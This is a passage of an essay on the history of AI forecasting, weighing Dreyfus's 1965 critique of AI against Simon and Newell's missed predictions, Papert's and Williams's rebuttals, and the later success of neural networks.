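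Dreyfus accepted that one program, Edward Feigenbaum's EPAM, matched human behavior well. It simulated how people memorize pairs of nonsense syllables, such as DAX and JIR. But Dreyfus thought this proved little, because the task had been designed to exclude meaning, and a theory of memorizing nonsense does not explain understanding.

These objections concern the quality of the theories, but the forecast concerned only their form, so a mistaken theory written as a program still counts toward it. Dreyfus seems to have recognized this, since he gave the forecast partial credit while rejecting the theories. He was less careful with the forecast's wording. In note 49 he mentions only theories "in the form of computer programs" and omits the alternative the forecast allowed, qualitative statements about programs.

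Simon and Newell's review of their own work, published in *American Psychologist* in 1971, shows why the alternative matters. They summed up their theory in a few general propositions, for example that only a few basic features of human information processing stay the same across people and tasks. These propositions describe what kind of program a person resembles, so they qualify under the second half of the forecast. But the review dealt with problem solving, which is one part of psychology, and the forecast was about "most theories".

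Most psychologists were nowhere near this point in 1967, so "partially fulfilled" was a generous assessment given the prediction's original wording and deadline. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found from the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder George Miller favored the new approach, that the center was still running no simulations of thinking in 1969. Its computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week in 1965–66, including 56 hours of debugging and maintenance. Simon recalled that even in his own department, most of the younger psychologists he and his colleagues tried to recruit "stuck as close to classical Behaviorism as they dared".

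Psychologists came to accept computational theories of the mind after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s. Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that researchers often accept a new tool as a model of the mind once they are used to working with it. Simon told them he found this explanation for the delay convincing. If they are right, the popularity of computational theories is weak evidence that the theories are true. That supports the doubt Dreyfus raised in note 49, although his reasons were different.

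Psychologists who study memory, perception and decision making now commonly state their theories as programs, but theories in much of the rest of psychology are still mostly verbal. Guest and Martin (2021), in *How Computational Modeling Can Force Theory Building in Psychological Science*, describe modeling as undervalued and urge psychologists to use it more, which suggests that most theories do not yet take that form. The forecast has come true for a large part of cognitive psychology, but probably not for psychology as a whole.

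## What the missed predictions were taken to prove

Dreyfus took the missed predictions as evidence that people think in ways no digital computer can reproduce. He argued that researchers kept missing their own deadlines because every branch of AI was stalling, and that this limit of computers explained the stalling. Papert, Bernard Williams and Simon each disputed parts of this argument, and later events have supported some of it and refuted the rest.

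### From missed forecasts to a limit

In 1965, Simon and Newell's forecasts were not due for another two years, so Dreyfus looked for others whose deadlines had passed. Herbert Gelernter, whose geometry program had done well on school theorems, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later. Dreyfus called this the first AI prediction short-range enough to have been "totally discredited."

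Another came from Edwin Reifler, who said in August 1957 that a device able to read a whole page at a glance was about two years away. In 1959 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a critic of machine translation, reported that the best estimates now put a reliable print reader five years away. By 1963 Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary, expected that for the foreseeable future such machines would handle only very uniform material, like typewritten pages.

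Dreyfus thought these misses had a common cause, because he saw the same pattern in game playing, problem solving and translation. Researchers succeeded early with simple tasks, announced large goals and then made little headway. His best example was translation, where Oettinger's 1954 dictionary converted words one at a time. Over the next ten years, five government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research without getting good translations. Bar-Hillel's explanation was that researchers had quickly solved many problems and thought only a few remained, but they had solved the easiest ones.

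Pattern recognition, the fourth field in Dreyfus's survey, fit the sequence of early success and later decline less well, because he wrote that it had "no simple early successes". It mattered to him because he thought the other three fields depended on it. For example, a chess player who notices an undefended rook has recognized a pattern before calculating any moves.

Dreyfus then asked whether progress was getting harder by degrees, as it does for an object approaching the speed of light, or whether the researchers were like a man who climbs a tree to reach the moon, whose first few meters are no evidence that he will get there. He argued for the second view. He held that people avoid the enormous searches that the programs could not handle, because they can use information at the edge of their attention, tell the essential from the inessential, and leave an ambiguity open until the context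 settles it. He sorted intelligent activity into four areas according to how much each depends on these abilities.

| Area | Dreyfus's examples in 1965 | What he expected of digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Learning nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Success |
| Simple formal | Nim, checkers, reading a typed page | Success |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, theorems that no mechanical procedure can decide | Success only to a small extent |
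| Non-formal | Riddles, translating natural language, recognizing varied or distorted patterns | Failure |

Dreyfus argued that significant developments in the complex formal and non-formal areas would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort". He wrote that the slowdown and the missed forecasts suggested the boundary "may be near". Twenty pages later he dropped the "may" and added that continued optimism bordered on self-delusion.

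The missed predictions are good evidence that the forecasters were overconfident, weaker evidence that the field had stalled, and very little evidence that digital computers cannot do the tasks at all.

### Overconfidence

Simon and Newell, Gelernter, and Reifler worked on different problems, but all expected results much too soon. Muehlhauser also treats Simon's 1957 talk as evidence of widespread over-optimism in the early years of AI.

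Dreyfus was picking his examples, so it is harder to say how widespread the optimism was. He remarked that Bar-Hillel "also likes to collect unfulfilled prophesies", and he did not count the forecasts that had come true. In a passage Dreyfus quoted, Gelernter recalled that three years earlier the dominant opinion had been that his geometry machine would not exist by 1960. That opinion was too pessimistic, but Dreyfus commented only on the forecast that had proved too hopeful. Forecasters as a group can also be too cautious. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of recent AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little.

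Simon did not concede that he had been overconfident. In June 1973 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that computers were now showing intuition and the ability to think for themselves. In his 1998 email to Rapaport, he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said that in an equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons, and added, "Some people never seem to learn."

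The predictions were successful only if the deadlines are ignored. None of the four had fully come true by 1967, and the dates for chess and mathematics were wrong by decades. Simon's reasons are also open to doubt, since he had based his hopes on heuristics, whereas Deep Blue won mainly by fast search. Simon and Munakata (1997) noted in *AI Lessons* that IBM avoided speaking of AI when commenting on the match and talked almost exclusively about its parallel processor.

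Simon gave a better defense when he told Berliner that such predictions galvanize a field. But a prediction made for that purpose is a goal, and nobody should use it to estimate when something will happen.

### The stagnation thesis

Papert argued that Dreyfus could not distinguish stagnation from steady progress that fell short of an extravagant forecast, because he never said how he measured progress or how much of it would prove him wrong. In Papert's view, Dreyfus judged each project by whether it had produced an intelligent machine, which was like judging aerodynamics researchers by whether they could fly. An outsider might mistakenly see stagnation in aviation when the first pioneers, who built and flew whole airplanes, gave way to specialists who worked on problems such as metals and could not have built one.

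Papert also objected that Dreyfus took most of the programs he discussed from a 1963 anthology of the field's earliest papers. Anyone who reads mainly early work will find early successes and little after them. This is a serious objection to what Dreyfus wrote about games and problem solving, and MacHack strengthened it when it appeared soon afterwards. The objection is weaker against his account of translation, for which he used assessments from 1963 and 1964 by people who knew the field.

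The print reader was a poor example of stagnation. Papert explained that the difficulty was economic, because a machine had to read print more cheaply than a typist could transcribe it. As computers became cheaper, companies brought out several dozen kinds of print reader. Dreyfus had compared their slow arrival with the rapid progress of the moon program, but Papert estimated that the moon program's research budget was 10,000 times larger. Reifler's forecast was wrong, but the delay was weak evidence about what computers could do.

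In 1973 Williams wrote in The New York Review of Books that AI researchers had learned that people were cleverer than they had supposed, and had become more cautious. He therefore considered the boasts and disappointments that Dreyfus recounted "of decreasing relevance" to the field's prospects.

In a reply printed in The New York Review of Books in June 1974, Dreyfus cited a survey of AI that the mathematician James Lighthill had written for the British research council. Lighthill found some encouragement in programs for highly specialized tasks, if their programmers had built in a great deal of human knowledge. He was wholly discouraged by general-purpose problem solvers, which seemed "as remote as ever". Dreyfus said this agreed with his own conclusion. It did for ambitious general programs such as GPS, but Lighthill was a little kinder to the specialized ones. Williams answered that he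 had expressed no particular optimism about AI and had not discussed Lighthill's question of whether the field deserved scarce research money.

In the same letter Dreyfus compared two recent projects. Terry Winograd had written a program that could converse about a display of blocks and pyramids. Eugene Charniak had tried and failed to write one that understood a single episode of a children's story. Only a few facts matter in a world of blocks, but a story draws on everything a child knows about owning, giving and wanting.

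This version of the stagnation thesis was better than the original because it gave a reason to expect success in some areas and failure in others. As history, the thesis is roughly right about machine translation and general problem solving up to the early 1970s, but wrong about chess, where programs kept improving.

### The claim about digital computers

Even where progress had stalled, the cause might have been computers with too little capacity or poor methods. Papert complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a computer with a thousand or a million times their capacity could do.

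Dreyfus also tended to treat the failure of one method as the failure of all methods. He argued that computers would take too long to search enormous lists, as if a machine looking up a telephone number had to read the directory from the first page. Alphabetical order makes that unnecessary. Programmers also had hash coding, which calculates an item's storage location from the item itself.

Dreyfus's neglect of numbers also weakened his table. He considered checkers programmable partly because a computer could explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert put the average number of legal moves in checkers at about seven, which gives roughly 80 quadrillion lines of play at that depth. A computer examining a million lines a second would need about 2,500 years to choose one move. Neither checkers nor chess allowed a search of that kind, so they differed in degree.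 In the 1972 version of the table, Dreyfus replaced checkers with tic-tac-toe.

Dreyfus also had arguments for a limit that did not depend on missed forecasts, including one about betting on horses. A bettor can usually go by the horse's age, jockey and past performance, but occasionally a race depends on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just fought with the owner. A program that checked every fact that might matter would never finish, and a program that left some out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that people leave things out too. The argument shows that a machine, like any bettor, cannot be infallible.

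Another argument was that the meaning of a word depends on its context, and the context depends on the meanings of the words in it. A program that had to settle each before the other could not settle either one. Dreyfus's example, in his 1974 letter, was the sentence "The book is in the pen." A reader who knows the usual sizes of books and pens will think of a playpen, but in a James Bond film the book might well be inside a fountain pen.

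Williams thought that Dreyfus had confused an ability with an experience. Solving a complex problem includes telling the essential from the inessential, so saying that machines cannot do this only repeats the claim that they cannot solve such problems. People may also have a distinctive experience when the promising part of a problem suddenly stands out. Perhaps no machine could have that experience, but Dreyfus had not shown that a machine would need it to solve the problem.

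In reply, Dreyfus denied offering a proof and conceded that a catalog of AI's failures "does not prove the impossibility of intelligent machines". As in 1972, he put the burden of proof on the optimists, who he wanted to show how a program could handle human context. Williams apologized for overlooking the denial but doubted that the book was consistent with it. Demanding proof is a fair response to someone who promises success by a certain date, but it gives no reason to predict failure.

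Dreyfus had also already conceded in 1965 that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain by solving the equations for its physical processes. He objected that nobody knew the equations and that solving them would take far too long. In a letter to the magazine from the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Yorick Wilks (1973) sided with Williams but saw a possible defense for Dreyfus. The mathematical result that digital computers can simulate analog systems applies only to the systems defined in its proof, and there might be others to which it does not apply.

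Researchers eventually got around the problem of context with neural networks, programs that adjust a very large number of numerical connections until their outputs fit the examples they learn from. This method required neither a list of relevant facts nor a simulation of the brain's physics. In 1965 Dreyfus had quoted with approval Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that would work naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Neural networks match that description fairly well. But Dreyfus insisted that machines with such flexibility "could not be digital computers", and today's neural networks run on digital computers. In the 1972 book he left open whether a "child computer" could learn its way to intelligence, though he doubted it.

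Dreyfus later narrowed his claim. In a 1988 essay, he and his brother Stuart distinguished between researchers who represented the world in symbols and those who simulated neurons and studied learning. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he added a long introduction that assessed neural networks separately from the older, symbolic approach. The title of his 1998 lecture, *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, limited the claim to programs that work on symbols. This claim has held up much better, since the most capable systems now learn from data and do not depend mainly on handwritten rules, but it differs from his 1960s claim, which covered every digital computer.

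### Dreyfus's own forecasts

Simon and Newell set a date for their forecasts, so anyone could check them in 1967. Dreyfus's forecasts were much harder to prove wrong because he didn't set a date, but the results are now clear enough to judge his table. He correctly expected success in the associationistic and simple formal areas. He was wrong about the complex formal area, where computers have beaten the best human players at chess and Go, and about the non-formal area, where programs on digital computers now translate ordinary prose, answer riddles and recognize distorted images.

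In *Alchemy and AI*, a set of course slides, Wollowski (2024) judged that neural networks outperformed people in every field Dreyfus had surveyed except problem solving. The solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 has weakened that exception. Wollowski also noted that the Go program AlphaGo Zero uses pattern recognition to evaluate positions. This supports Dreyfus's view that better game playing would depend on pattern recognition, but not his view that digital computers would be incapable of it.

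Dreyfus also forecast that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot", arguing that any heuristic that shortens a search will sometimes discard the winning line. On the next page he admitted that for chess this was only a practical objection. In practice the forecast failed for chess, because programs now outplay everyone. A person might still find a win that a particular program misses, but people miss far more wins than programs do.

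Dreyfus did better when he recommended that people and computers work together. He expected a chess player who could use a machine to count out the alternatives to be "a formidable opponent". Kasparov tried this in 1998, in a match where both players used computers.

Later judgments of Dreyfus have depended partly on when people made them. In *Embedded or embodied*, published a year before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Collins (1996) accepted his arguments and predictions as valid but found three essential faults in the book. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) used Dreyfus's 1965 paper as one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. In *AI prediction case study 2*, the version they posted online, they called his predictions "astoundingly prescient" and often right for the right reasons. They credited him with noticing the cycle of success and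 disappointment and understanding how much trouble ambiguity would cause. They thought his main fault was pushing his predictions to extremes, especially in claiming that AI might be near its limit. They gave no weight to his later statement that he had never called AI's goals impossible, because the 1965 paper strongly suggests a limit.

Their assessment is generous in places. They credit Dreyfus with predicting that decent chess programs were a long way off, but MacHack beat him within about two years. They also say he seemed very knowledgeable about work in AI, which is hard to reconcile with his claim about searching twenty moves ahead in checkers.

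Dreyfus's 1965 paper predicted success in two of the four areas and gave reasons for expecting trouble in the others. A commenter on the post was therefore unfair to the paper in thinking there was nothing to learn from Dreyfus because he always answered "never". The commenter compared him to a program that puts every case in the most common category and is right 75 percent of the time without having learned anything.
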